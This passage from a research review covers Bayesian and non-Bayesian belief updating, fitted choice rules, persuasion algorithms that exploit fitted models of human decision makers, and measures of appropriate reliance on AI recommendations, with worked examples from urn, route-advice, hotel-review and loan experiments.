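Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several of these experiments in *Who is More Bayesian*. In one, the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether showed Californian students six balls drawn with replacement from either cage A or cage B, and asked which cage they came from. Two thirds of the balls in A were marked N, compared with half in B. The prior probability of A was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and each student made at most 20 choices, without feedback. Suppose the prior is 1/3 and four of the six balls are marked N. The sample has the same proportions as cage A, so someone who judges by resemblance picks A. But the likelihood ratio is only 1.4, so the probability of A is 41% and a Bayesian picks B. Psychologists call this reliance on resemblance the *representativeness heuristic*, and Grether's model represents it as a β larger than α.

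The 221 students with usable data in Mu and colleagues' study seem on average to have over-reacted to the sample. In a model that adds random error to the final choice, β was 2.38 and α was 1.86, a significant difference. When Mu and colleagues instead added the error to the belief, the estimates were 1.05 and 0.97, and they could not reject Bayes's rule. The first model fits better, but conclusions about the students' beliefs depend on whether the error is assumed to arise in the choice or in the belief.

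The same problem arises whenever α and β are equal. A person's belief is then always on the same side of 0.5 as the Bayesian one, however large or small the exponents are, so without random error she would make exactly the same choices as a Bayesian. Random error makes it possible in principle to infer the size of the exponents from her choices, but it doesn't help much in practice. Mu and colleagues compare one person whose exponents are both 0.8 and whose noise level is 0.2 with another whose three values are a hundred times smaller. When the evidence makes cage A 90% likely, the first is 85% confident in A and the second 50.4%. By their formula, the first picks A 97% of the time and the second 99%. When the evidence makes A 60% likely, both pick it 69% of the time.

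The same doubt applies to the parameters that Cheng and colleagues estimated from real verdicts. They fitted α and β separately for each of 446 Old Bailey sessions, covering 56,623 cases. They treated each session's verdicts as if one judge had given them, although juries gave the verdicts. Such parameters can still help predict verdicts, but they are weak evidence of what anyone in the courtroom believed.

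### Individuals, types and averages

An average β describes individuals poorly, so Mu and colleagues also sorted the participants into three types. With one statistical method, about half of the Californian students had beliefs that barely moved from 0.5, 32% had Bayesian beliefs with a lot of noise, and 19% gave the prior too much weight. With another method, about half relied on representativeness and everyone else was a noisy Bayesian. The two methods give largely the same estimates of the point at which each type switches from one cage to the other, which is what researchers can infer from the choices.

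In a later experiment, 79 students at the University of Wisconsin used the same six-ball design on one day and a seven-ball design on another. The estimates from the six-ball choices were as follows:

| Share of students | β (evidence) | α (prior) | Noise | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.48 | 1.40 | 0.07 | Close to Bayesian choices |
| 24% | 1.25 | 2.27 | 0.22 | Too much weight on the prior |
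| 44% | 2.48 | 1.39 | 0.32 | Too much weight on the sample |

One classroom population showed both over-reaction and under-reaction to the same evidence, and an average would hide both. Individual students agreed with the Bayesian choice on 54% to 100% of their trials, averaging about 82%.

Mu and colleagues prefer to measure efficiency, which is a person's expected chance of picking the right cage divided by a Bayesian's. It was 96.5% for these students and 93% for the Californians, because most mistakes occurred when the two cages were almost equally likely and picking the less likely one barely lowered the chance of being right. These figures make the students look better than they were, because even guessing gives a high efficiency. A Bayesian in the Californian experiment would be right only 70% of the time, so a student who tossed a coin would have an efficiency of 71%. The Californian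 students closed about three quarters of the gap in accuracy between tossing a coin and being Bayesian.

The Wisconsin experiment also allows the model to be tested on the same people in a new game. In the seven-ball design, 40% of the balls in A and 60% of those in B were marked N, so a large number of Ns was now evidence for B. With parameters from the six-ball choices, the model predicted the average choice rates in the seven-ball design fairly well, including this reversal, though any rule based on likelihood ratios would predict the reversal. When Mu and colleagues fitted the model again to the seven-ball choices, the parameters had changed significantly (p = 0.002). People seem to have adjusted their rules to the game, so a person's α and β may not carry over even when the model predicts the average well.

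Another pair of economists, Charles Holt and Angela Smith, asked people for probabilities instead of choices. Each of 22 participants saw up to four draws from one of two cups and reported the probability that it was cup A. The experimenters then drew a random number between 0 and 1. If it was below the reported probability, the participant won a prize if the cup was A. Otherwise, the participant won the prize with a probability equal to the random number. Participants had the best chance of winning if they reported their true belief, though some may not have understood why.

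Mu and colleagues could estimate the exponents directly because participants stated their beliefs. About 45% of the participants were Bayesian apart from noise, and the rest gave the prior too much weight. The noise was large enough that an error of one standard deviation would move a noisy Bayesian's answer from the correct 79% to 61% or 91%. The participants who gave the prior too much weight were much more consistent. If everyone had picked the cup they thought more likely, this group would have been right more often than the Bayesians, which suggests that noise in beliefs can harm choices between two options more than bias does.

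In a web-based version of the experiment, 62% of participants gave too much weight to the prior, 38% gave too much to the sample, and no group was Bayesian. When the model was fitted to the laboratory participants' answers after one or two draws, it predicted the median answers after three or four draws well. But it classed 27% of people as Bayesian on the shorter samples and 55% on the longer ones, so here too it was better at predicting the group than at finding a stable trait in each person.

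### Weak and strong evidence

Differences in the strength of the evidence may explain part of the disagreement about over- and under-reaction. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. They propose that this happens because people perceive the strength of a signal imprecisely.

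In Grether's model, β would then depend on *L*. Suppose a person treats 1.2-to-1 evidence as if it were 1.5 to 1, and 9-to-1 evidence as if it were 4 to 1. Her β is 2.2 for the first and 0.63 for the second. A researcher who measured β only with strong evidence would call her cautious and badly underestimate her response to weak evidence. The market results combine the behaviour of many people, so they can't show whether the same individuals overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

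### The order of evidence

A person's final belief may depend on the order of the evidence, while a Bayesian's does not. In a *primacy effect*, early items count for more, and in a *recency effect*, late items do. Grether's model can produce either effect. If α is below 1 at each step, the person repeatedly discounts the early items, which produces recency. If α is above 1, she repeatedly amplifies them, which produces primacy.

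The best-known psychological account is the *belief-adjustment model* of Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn. The person starts from her current belief and adjusts it for each item. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, summarise its central assumption, a contrast effect: the stronger the current belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. In a simple version, with a current belief *S* and an item of strength *s* between 0 and 1, the new belief is

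S + s · (1 − S) after a positive item

S − s · S after a negative item

Suppose a belief starts at 0.30 and a person sees one positive and one negative item, each of strength 0.5. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to 0.65 and then falls to 0.325. If it comes last, the belief falls to 0.15 and then rises to 0.575. The difference between the final beliefs, 0.25, is the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief. With two positive items, the order doesn't matter, because each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt. The model therefore predicts recency, meaning a greater influence of later items, for conflicting evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the prediction about consistent evidence to auditors, who gather evidence one piece at a time.

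*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support the prediction for conflicting evidence. Recency was larger when the conflicting items differed more in value, as the product of strengths implies, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

Evidence from legal judgments is more mixed, with some experiments finding primacy and others recency. This may be because researchers ask for judgments at different points. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 online participants a summary of a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Half saw the defence evidence first. Some participants gave a judgment after every item, and the others only after each set of four.

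People who judged item by item gave an average final probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts also depended on the order. Among those who judged whole sets, neither differed reliably with the order. This contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that complex tasks would produce recency however people gave their judgments. In a second study, 93 participants judged the first set item by item and the second as a whole, and the averages of 61% and 55% did not differ significantly. The recency effect therefore seems to depend on people revising a stated belief as each late item arrives. People in the hotel game also respond after every message, so recency in their view of the adviser is plausible, although the game's payoffs and feedback are very different.

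Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. From these answers and each participant's previous belief, they calculated what a Bayesian would believe next. When people judged the evidence item by item, their average judgment did not differ significantly from the Bayesian one at any single stage. When they judged the defence evidence as a set, after the prosecution evidence, they over-reacted to it, putting guilt at 50% on average when their own answers implied 63%.

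The item-by-item results seem contradictory, because Bayes's rule can't produce a recency effect if the strength of each item is fixed. The order may have changed how strong people thought the items were, or small errors may have built up. The calculation restarts from the person's stated belief at every stage, so it would miss a slight bias repeated seven times, and the gap between stated and Bayesian beliefs was significant over all the stages together (p = 0.004). The comparisons also use group averages, in which one person's over-reaction can cancel another's under-reaction. To use this method for prediction, a researcher would need the participants' ratings of evidence they had not yet seen.

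### When an adviser selects the evidence

In an urn experiment, the number of balls of each color in the urns determines the likelihood ratio. When an adviser selects the evidence, the ratio also depends on how he selects it. Suppose a randomly picked review is three times as likely to be glowing for a good hotel as for a bad one. An adviser who looks for the best review may find a glowing one for 90% of good hotels and 60% of bad ones, so the ratio is only 1.5. A Bayesian who knows this and starts with a 0.30 probability that the hotel is good will move to 0.391.

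A researcher who overlooks the selection and uses a ratio of 3 will expect a belief of 0.563. To explain the smaller change, she will estimate a β of 0.37 and wrongly conclude that the decision maker, a perfect Bayesian, under-reacts to evidence. This β partly reflects the decision maker's judgment of the first adviser rather than a stable trait. If the next adviser picks reviews at random and the decision maker knows it, the correct belief is 0.563, but the fitted model will still predict 0.391.

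## From belief to choice: fitted choice rules and whether they help an adviser

An updating rule produces a belief, but researchers usually observe only a choice. A choice rule links the two. Researchers fit choice rules to predict what people will do, and an adviser can use a fitted rule to decide which recommendation or evidence to send. A rule that predicts well doesn't always make the adviser more successful, so whether it helps the adviser has to be tested separately.

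### Best response, logit choice and past outcomes

Under *best response*, a person always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. A judge who earns one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, whether she puts the probability of guilt at 51% or 99%.

*Logit choice*, the usual form of what economists call quantal response, makes the better action more likely but not certain:

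P(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ exp(λ · u(a′))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff from action *a*, and the sum is over all available actions. With λ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as λ grows her choices approach the best response. A judge with λ = 5 convicts with probability 0.50 when she believes the probability of guilt is 50%, 0.73 when it is 60% and 0.98 when it is 90%. The formula follows if a person adds a random error from a particular distribution to each payoff and takes the action with the highest total. The error can represent variation in one person's choices or differences between people that the model leaves out.

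The choice rule matters a great deal to an adviser. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor brings the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50% in 60% of cases. A best-responding judge convicts in all of those cases, but a judge with λ = 5 convicts in only half of them, so the overall conviction rate drops to 30%. *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (Tang and Ho, 2021) derives the best policy against such a judge. In this example, the best investigation wrongly incriminates about 21% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. An incriminating result then raises the judge's belief in guilt to 68%, she convicts after 85% of such results, and the overall conviction rate rises to 38%.

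*Probability weighting* distorts the belief before the choice rule applies. Tang and Ho use affine distortion.

Some models predict choices directly from past outcomes, without modelling beliefs. Under *hyperbolic discounting of past outcomes*, an outcome from *k* trials ago is weighted in proportion to 1/*k*, so the tenth most recent outcome has 1/10 of the weight of the latest one. *Exponential smoothing* instead moves an option's score a fixed fraction of the way to each new outcome. If that fraction is a half, the tenth most recent outcome has only 1/512 of the weight of the latest one. A bad experience therefore affects predictions for much longer in a hyperbolic model.

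### Fitting by maximum likelihood

*Maximum-likelihood fitting* selects the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be good or bad and a person updates by Bayes's rule, so her posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio *L*. To keep the arithmetic simple, let her choice depend on the odds rather than on payoffs:

odds of accepting = (posterior odds)^λ

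Equivalently, the probability of accepting is a logistic function of λ times the posterior log-odds. For each candidate value of λ, we calculate the probability of the choice she made on each trial and multiply these probabilities together. We keep the value with the highest product.

| Trial | Evidence | Choice | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 for good | Accept | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
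| 2 | 9 to 1 for good | Accept | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 for good | Decline | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3 to 1 for bad | Decline | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Product | | | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.080 |

A finer search puts the maximum at λ = 0.95. Computers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising log loss on the training data. Four trials are far too few for a reliable estimate, since λ = 0.5 makes the choices only 13% less probable than the best value does.

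The third trial also shows why fitted models need random error. A best-responding Bayesian would never decline a hotel that is probably good, so a model without random error would assign that choice, and therefore the whole sequence, a probability of zero.

### A noisy chooser or a cautious updater

Now suppose the person may follow Grether's rule instead of Bayes's. With an even prior, the old odds are 1, so α has no effect and the posterior odds are L^β. The choice rule then gives

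odds of accepting = (L^β)^λ = L^(λβ)

Only the product λβ affects her choices, so only the product can be estimated. The four trials above show that λβ is about 0.95, but even many more trials with an even prior wouldn't determine λ or β separately.

Suppose two people see evidence that favors a hotel being good by 3 to 1. One is a noisy Bayesian (β = 1, λ = 0.5), who puts the probability that the hotel is good at 0.75 but accepts only 63% of the time. The other is a cautious updater (β = 0.5, λ = 1), who puts it at 0.63 and also accepts 63% of the time. Their acceptance rates match for every strength of evidence.

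This doesn't matter for predictions in the same game, but it can in a new one. If the prior falls to 0.30 and both people use it correctly (α = 1), the noisy Bayesian accepts after the same evidence 53% of the time and the cautious updater 43%. A researcher can therefore vary the prior to separate λ from β, but must assume a value for α, because choices under different priors identify only the products λα and λβ. Asking people for their beliefs would also help, as would changing the payoffs, if the belief at which accepting becomes worthwhile moves by a known amount.

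Tang and Ho's fitted model has a similar problem. It combines logit choice with affine weighting, and the reference belief can differ for each prior. If γ is the weight on the reference belief, the slope of the choice curve depends only on λ(1 − γ). Within limits, a less noisy person with a more distorted belief has exactly the same choice curve as a noisier person with a less distorted belief, if the reference beliefs are adjusted to match. So we can't tell from a good fit how much of the departure from Bayesian best response comes from beliefs and how much from choices.

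### How well the rules predict held-out choices

In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2012) studied repeated route advice with online workers. On each of 25 simulated days, a program recommended one of four roads, and the driver chose a road and then learned the travel time. Faster trips earned the driver a bigger bonus, but the program was meant to save fuel. Only the program had the day's traffic data.

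Four models were fitted to 2,250 choices by 90 people. Each model scores the four roads by their past travel times, and a fifth option, "follow the advice", by how well the advice has worked out. A logit rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the fifth option's probability is added to that of the recommended road. If all five scores are equal, the driver takes the recommended road 40% of the time and each of the other three 20%.

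In ten-fold cross-validation, hyperbolic discounting had the best negative log-likelihood (log loss summed over choices), at 169.4. Exponential smoothing scored 172.2, a plain average of past times 178.5, and an average over the last seven days 186.9. If each figure covers one test fold of 225 choices, as its size suggests, the hyperbolic model typically gave the driver's actual choice a probability of 47%, versus 46.5% for exponential smoothing and 25% for random guessing.

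The hyperbolic model's small lead may not come from discounting. The model assigns a road a high default time on every day the driver doesn't take it, while exponential smoothing leaves the road's score unchanged. Roads the driver took recently will therefore usually look better, so the model may be capturing habit. Its discount parameter δ is also confounded with λ. It divides every past day's time by the same amount, so only the ratio λ/δ affects the model's predictions.

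Azaria, Gal and colleagues later published a longer paper under the same title, with a second game in which 272 people set a car's climate control. Drivers saw the heat load, chose one of ten power levels and could follow the advice partway. When the researchers refitted the winning route model to this game, it came last of seven, with a score of 863.8. The best model, which scored 677.3, kept hyperbolic discounting but added the driver's comfort, trust in the advice and gradual learning about which settings felt comfortable. The form of a choice rule may therefore need to change with the game, even if discounting still works.

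Tang and Ho tested the two halves of the Bayesian best-response assumption separately. They gave 400 online workers 20 urn questions each and paid three cents per correct answer. Urn X had a prior probability of 0.4 for half the workers and 0.2 for the rest. They chose the balls so that a red draw gave urn X the same eight Bayesian posteriors, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups. Bayesians would behave identically in the two groups, and best responders would switch abruptly from Y to X at a posterior of 0.5.

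Instead, choices differed between the groups at the same posterior, and the share choosing X rose gradually. In five-fold cross-validation, the model with logit choice and weighting had squared errors of 0.051 for the low prior and 0.042 for the high one. Bayesian best response, with an allowance for workers who guess, had errors of 0.123 for both. But Tang and Ho did not test a Bayesian model with logit choice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weighting adds. The gradual curve is an average, so it could also come from people who each switch abruptly at a different point. The random split left all eight posteriors in the training data, so the test shows little about how well the model would predict responses to other kinds of evidence.

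In Yu, Tang and colleagues (2023), *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning*, the receiver is a buyer who sees the result of an imperfect product inspection, knows how often good and bad products pass, and decides whether to buy. One hundred online workers each made 20 such decisions, with randomly drawn priors, payoffs and inspections. On the held-out fifth of the data, about 400 choices, Bayesian best response was 56.2% accurate, the Tang and Ho model 73.5% and a neural network 77.0%. With so few choices, the network's 3.5-point lead is uncertain if the figures come from a single split.

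Choices in the hotel game are harder to predict because the evidence is text and the history matters. In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021) used the data of Apel and colleagues to predict one trial ahead. Their best model was a recurrent neural network, which reads the trials in order. Its inputs were 42 hand-designed features of the review text, a summary of the session so far, and the hotel and review scores, which only the adviser can see. It reached 82.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 73.2% on new pairs of players and new hotels, where always predicting "accept" is about 73% accurate. Replacing the hand-designed text features with BERT, a pretrained language model, lowered the scores to 80.8% and 68.3%.

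### What happens when an adviser uses the model

For each of the eight urn compositions they had already used, Tang and Ho multiplied the chance of a red ball by the share of workers who then chose X, the choice the adviser wants. With the higher prior, the best composition for a Bayesian best responder leads to a posterior of 0.5, but the best one given the workers' actual choices leads to a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. The fitted model identified the best composition correctly, but on the same data used to fit it. The calculation also ignores workers who chose X after a blue ball, and Tang and Ho did not test a new adviser.

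Azaria and Rabinovich's team tested their adviser on new drivers. It recommends the road with the lowest weighted sum of fuel and travel time, and finds the best weight by simulating thousands of drivers with a fitted model. The researchers compared the hyperbolic model with an ε-greedy one, in which a driver usually takes the option that has worked best so far and sometimes tries another at random. The last row of the table comes from the longer paper, whose adviser used the hyperbolic model to simulate the consequences of each recommendation before making it.

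| Adviser | Weight on fuel | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | none | 6.20 | 64.0 | none |
| Always the fastest road | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Always the road using least fuel | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| Weighted sum, ε-greedy model | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Weighted sum, hyperbolic model | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Planning ahead, hyperbolic model | none | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |

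The adviser with the hyperbolic model saved the most fuel, even though drivers followed its advice less often than they followed the ε-greedy version's. How often drivers accept advice is therefore a poor measure of how well the adviser meets its goal. Under new road conditions, the hyperbolic version's lead fell from 12% to between 3% and 5%.

This is good evidence for the adviser but weaker evidence for the model behind it. Azaria and colleagues never scored the ε-greedy model on held-out choices, so we don't know whether it predicts worse. The driver model influences the weighted adviser only through the weight, so any model that led to a weight of 0.58 would have produced the same recommendations, however badly it predicted individual choices.

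The planning adviser relied on the same hyperbolic model for every recommendation and led to more fuel use. The weighted adviser also did better in the climate game, where average power use was 3.95 with its advice, 4.36 with the planning adviser's and 5.20 with no advice. The longer paper suggests that the model's errors affect planning more because planning relies on the model more heavily. That is plausible, but the planner in the climate game also used a simpler driver model to make the computation feasible, which may explain part of the difference.

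Yu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Their neural network, HAIDNet, takes the prior and the payoffs as input and outputs an inspection policy, meaning the probability of each inspection result for a good and a bad product. Training adjusts HAIDNet's weights to raise the purchase rate predicted by a fixed model of the buyer, across about 100,000 invented problems. In the experiment, they randomly assigned each of 200 new workers to one of four policies.

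| Buyer model behind the policy | Accuracy on held-out choices | Purchases by new workers | Average payoff to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random policy) | none | 48.9% | 0.663 |
| Bayesian best response | 56.2% | 52.4% | 0.634 |
| Tang and Ho's model | 73.5% | 62.1% | 0.565 |
| Neural network | 77.0% | 66.7% | 0.532 |

Here the models that predicted better also produced better advisers, at the buyers' expense. Both fitted models significantly beat Bayesian best response (p < 0.01), but Yu and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two.

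The neural network's forecast was too high, however. Yu and colleagues trained five versions of the network, whose policies had simulated purchase rates between 69.7% and 72.6%, and used the policy with the highest rate. Real workers bought 66.7% of the time. Some of that gap may be chance, but a gap is expected when optimising against an imperfect model, because the procedure favours policies for which the model overestimates purchases. Choosing the best of five adds to the bias.

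### When a good predictor makes a worse adviser

Raifer and colleagues built their hotel adviser around the model that was 82.4% accurate. Before each message, the program searches possible continuations of the session. The decision-maker model predicts the response to each of the seven reviews, and a second model estimates how many later hotels the person will accept.

In simulation, the adviser got an average of 7.02 out of ten hotels accepted, more than any of the simpler rules. The best of these, always sending the highest-scored review, averaged 6.89. But five of the six simulated decision makers were versions of the model the adviser used for planning, four of them with the acceptance probability shifted up or down. With the sixth, which used BERT, always sending the highest-scored review averaged 7.82, compared with 7.04 for the adviser.

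The simple rule also did better than the planning adviser when Raifer and colleagues had each one play 100 human decision makers. The simple rule got 8.03 hotels accepted. The planning adviser got 7.44, about the same as the 7.36 that human advisers had achieved earlier. Decision makers also earned more with the simple rule, averaging 2.21 points compared with 1.03 with the planning adviser.

The planning adviser did better on the four hotels that were bad deals and worse on the six that were good ones. Raifer and colleagues note that the two advisers were nearly equal, at 6.51 and 6.60, among people who accepted at most eight hotels. But that comparison excludes half of the simple rule's players and only 30% of the planner's, all for accepting too often, which was the adviser's goal. The simulation probably underestimated how many people would accept nearly everything from an adviser who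 always sends the best review.

A model that predicts people's choices more accurately can still lead an adviser to send the wrong message. Suppose people accept 70% of the time after review A and 60% of the time after review B. A model that predicts 64% and 66% is off by only six points on each, but it ranks B above A. A model that predicts 95% and 40% is much less accurate, but it ranks them correctly. An adviser needs the correct ranking of the messages it could send, while a held-out score measures average error on the messages that earlier advisers did send. If the fitted adviser behaves differently from those earlier ones, it will also create histories that were rare in the training data.

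### Learning the bias while persuading

An adviser could also learn about the decision maker during the session instead of from earlier data. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) assumes that the sender knows the receiver's updating rule from the start. Pan and colleagues instead ask how much the adviser loses by having to learn the weight in the affine rule from the receiver's actions. They measure this loss as *regret*, the adviser's total shortfall over *T* rounds compared with an adviser who knew the weight all along.

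Repeatedly halving the range of possible weights leads to regret that grows at most like log *T*. Pan and colleagues improve on this because overestimating the weight does much more harm than underestimating it. In the court example, a prosecutor who knows that the judge gives new evidence a weight of 0.50 convicts 43% of defendants. If he thinks the weight is 0.45, he uses slightly stronger evidence than necessary and convicts 40%. If he thinks it is 0.55, his evidence would raise a Bayesian's belief in guilt to only 0.66 instead of the necessary 0.70, and the judge acquits everyone.

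So he should approach the true weight from below. He starts with the lowest possible weight and raises his guess in equal steps until an incriminating result fails to produce a conviction. The true weight must then lie between his last two guesses. He goes back to the last successful guess and continues with the step size squared: 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Six passes locate the weight to within one millionth, with at most one failure in each. Halving the range each time would take 20 tests, many of which could fail.

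Pan and colleagues prove that the regret of this method grows no faster than log log *T*, and that no method's regret can grow more slowly. They extend the upper bound to any finite number of states and actions. They also prove that a receiver who follows the affine rule does no worse on average with the adviser than with no information. The falling payoffs in the HAIDNet experiment are consistent with this result, because that experiment compared different policies and had no group without information.

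Pan and colleagues support the method with these proofs and a simulation, but they did not test it on people. Like halving, the method can fail if the judge sometimes chooses at random, because a single chance acquittal could lead the prosecutor to rule out the true weight for the rest of the session. They leave noisy actions to future work.

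## Models of when people follow an AI recommendation

Many AI programs give the decision maker a conclusion, such as "this borrower will default", instead of evidence. They often include a confidence level. She can still examine the case herself, and she may already have an opinion when the recommendation arrives. If her final answer matches the program's, she may have relied on the recommendation or reached the same answer on her own. A model that doesn't distinguish these cases will mispredict what she does when the recommendation changes.

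### Following, overriding and the constant baseline

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings, each shown with photographs, specifications and an answer that a language model had produced in advance. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time. The table divides the 3,840 trials into four outcomes.

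| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed the AI | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Person overrode the AI | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Researchers usually define *appropriate reliance* as following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. By that definition, participants relied appropriately in 63.9% of trials. They would have done better if they had always followed the AI, because only about a third of their overrides corrected an error.

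Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, so a program that always predicts "follow" is right 69.5% of the time, though its macro-F1 is only 41%. Predicting that people always choose the correct answer would be right just 63.9% of the time. Knowing whether the AI is right wouldn't raise the accuracy above 69.5%, because participants followed most recommendations in both cases (72% of correct ones and 61% of wrong ones). It would only lower the log loss from 0.615 to 0.610.

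The baseline also depends on what the program displays. Participants who saw only the AI's overall answer followed it in 64.9% of trials. Others also saw separate answers based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each, and they followed the overall answer in 74.1% of trials. Always predicting that people will follow the AI would therefore be right about nine percentage points more often with the fuller display. The fuller display made people follow both correct and wrong advice more often, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

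A model that uses the listing's content might do better than the constant. In a statistical model of which answers were correct, Mishra and colleagues found large differences between listings and almost none between participants. Whether the AI got a listing right explains part of the variation between listings, but by a rough calculation about half remains.

### Reliance when the person has her own answer

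Mishra and colleagues did not record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so the 69.5% agreement with the AI could reflect a lot of reliance or a little. Assuming people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they switched to its answer in 24% of disagreements (9.5 of every 40) if they would have agreed with it on 60% of listings anyway, and in 39% if they would have agreed on 50%.

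Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define the level of reliance using disagreements alone:

reliance = P(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own answer)

The definition assumes that the person forms her own answer to each case, that she consults the AI's answer before making the final decision, and that the researcher knows both answers. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. A researcher can ask for the person's answer before showing the AI's, but this makes people think about the case first, which may change how they respond to the AI.

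Another option is to compare people who get advice with a control group who don't, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for datasets without first answers. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the advised group do, the estimated acceptance rate is 30/40, or 75%. The method sets the rate to zero when everyone in the control group agrees with the AI. Such a case contains no information about reliance, so counting it as zero makes the average too low.

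The definition also affects how to score a forecast. If a person's initial answer matches the AI's in 70% of cases, and she always keeps it when it does, a model can predict her final answers with 85% accuracy while being right on only half of the disagreements. Scoring the disagreements separately would reveal this.

### The right level of reliance in the wrong cases

The usual definition of appropriate reliance counts following wrong advice as a failure, even if the advice had an 80% chance of being right and the person made a good decision given what she could know. Guo and colleagues instead compare her with an ideal decision maker who sees the same case, her answer and the AI's, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and picks the one more likely to be right.

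Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 80% of the 60 routine cases and 30% of the 40 unusual ones. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers. The ideal decision maker follows it only in the routine cases and gets 76 right, so the appropriate level of reliance is 60%. But a person who follows the AI in a random 60% of cases gets only 52 right. Someone who follows it in a random 80% gets 56 right, despite relying on it more than the appropriate level.

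Guo and colleagues split the second person's shortfall of 20 answers into two parts. If she still followed the AI 80% of the time, she could have got 68 answers right by following it in every routine case and only 20 unusual ones. She loses 8 answers by relying on the AI too much (*reliance loss*) and 12 by relying on it in the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*). Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by 16 answers, the most that combining the two opinions could add in this example.

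Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their performance. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people relied on it more than the ideal decision maker would, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from their opinions.

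Their main estimate of the ideal score is too generous, because almost every case in these data is unique and the calculation in effect gives the ideal decision maker the correct answer. A more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, led them to the same conclusions.

Researchers still don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found three competing views of it in 22 experiments, so results from different papers may not be comparable. They also separate reliance (a behaviour) from trust (an attitude). A person may distrust a program and still have to use it.

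### Weighing the AI's confidence against one's own

*Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* (Wang, Lu and Yin, 2022) compared many models of how people decide whether to follow an AI's advice. In the study, 404 online workers each read 40 loan applications and predicted whether the borrower would default. For each application, an AI program recommended an answer and gave a confidence level, which the workers knew to be accurate on average. Workers gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. They were not told during the task whether any answer was right.

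Each model first calculates how good it is to accept or reject the recommendation, then turns the result into a probability of accepting. Let *c* be the probability that the AI is right, and let a wrong answer cost *f* times what a right one earns. The expected payoffs, in units of the reward, are

accept: c − f · (1 − c)

reject: (1 − c) − f · c

Accepting is better whenever *c* is above 0.5, whatever the penalty. The AI's confidence in its own recommendation is never below 0.5, so a person who considered only that confidence should always accept. Among the models that ignore the person's own opinion, the most accurate was one in which she takes the better action with a fixed probability. Accepting is always the better action in these models, so this one predicts the same probability of acceptance every time. It beat the models in which acceptance rises with the AI's confidence, but not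 a logistic regression that used the loan's features and the AI's answer and confidence.

Wang and colleagues then added the person's own opinion. Suppose the AI is 80% confident that a borrower will default, while the person thinks the chance of default is only 40%. The four rules they tested combine these opinions as follows:

| Rule | Combined probability that the AI is right |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.60 |
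| Multiply the odds (naive Bayes) | 0.73 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.62 |
| Multiply the odds, then raise them to the power γ (adjusted naive Bayes, here with γ = 0.3) | 0.57 |

The last rule reduces to naive Bayes when γ = 1 and to the average of the log-odds when γ = 0.5.

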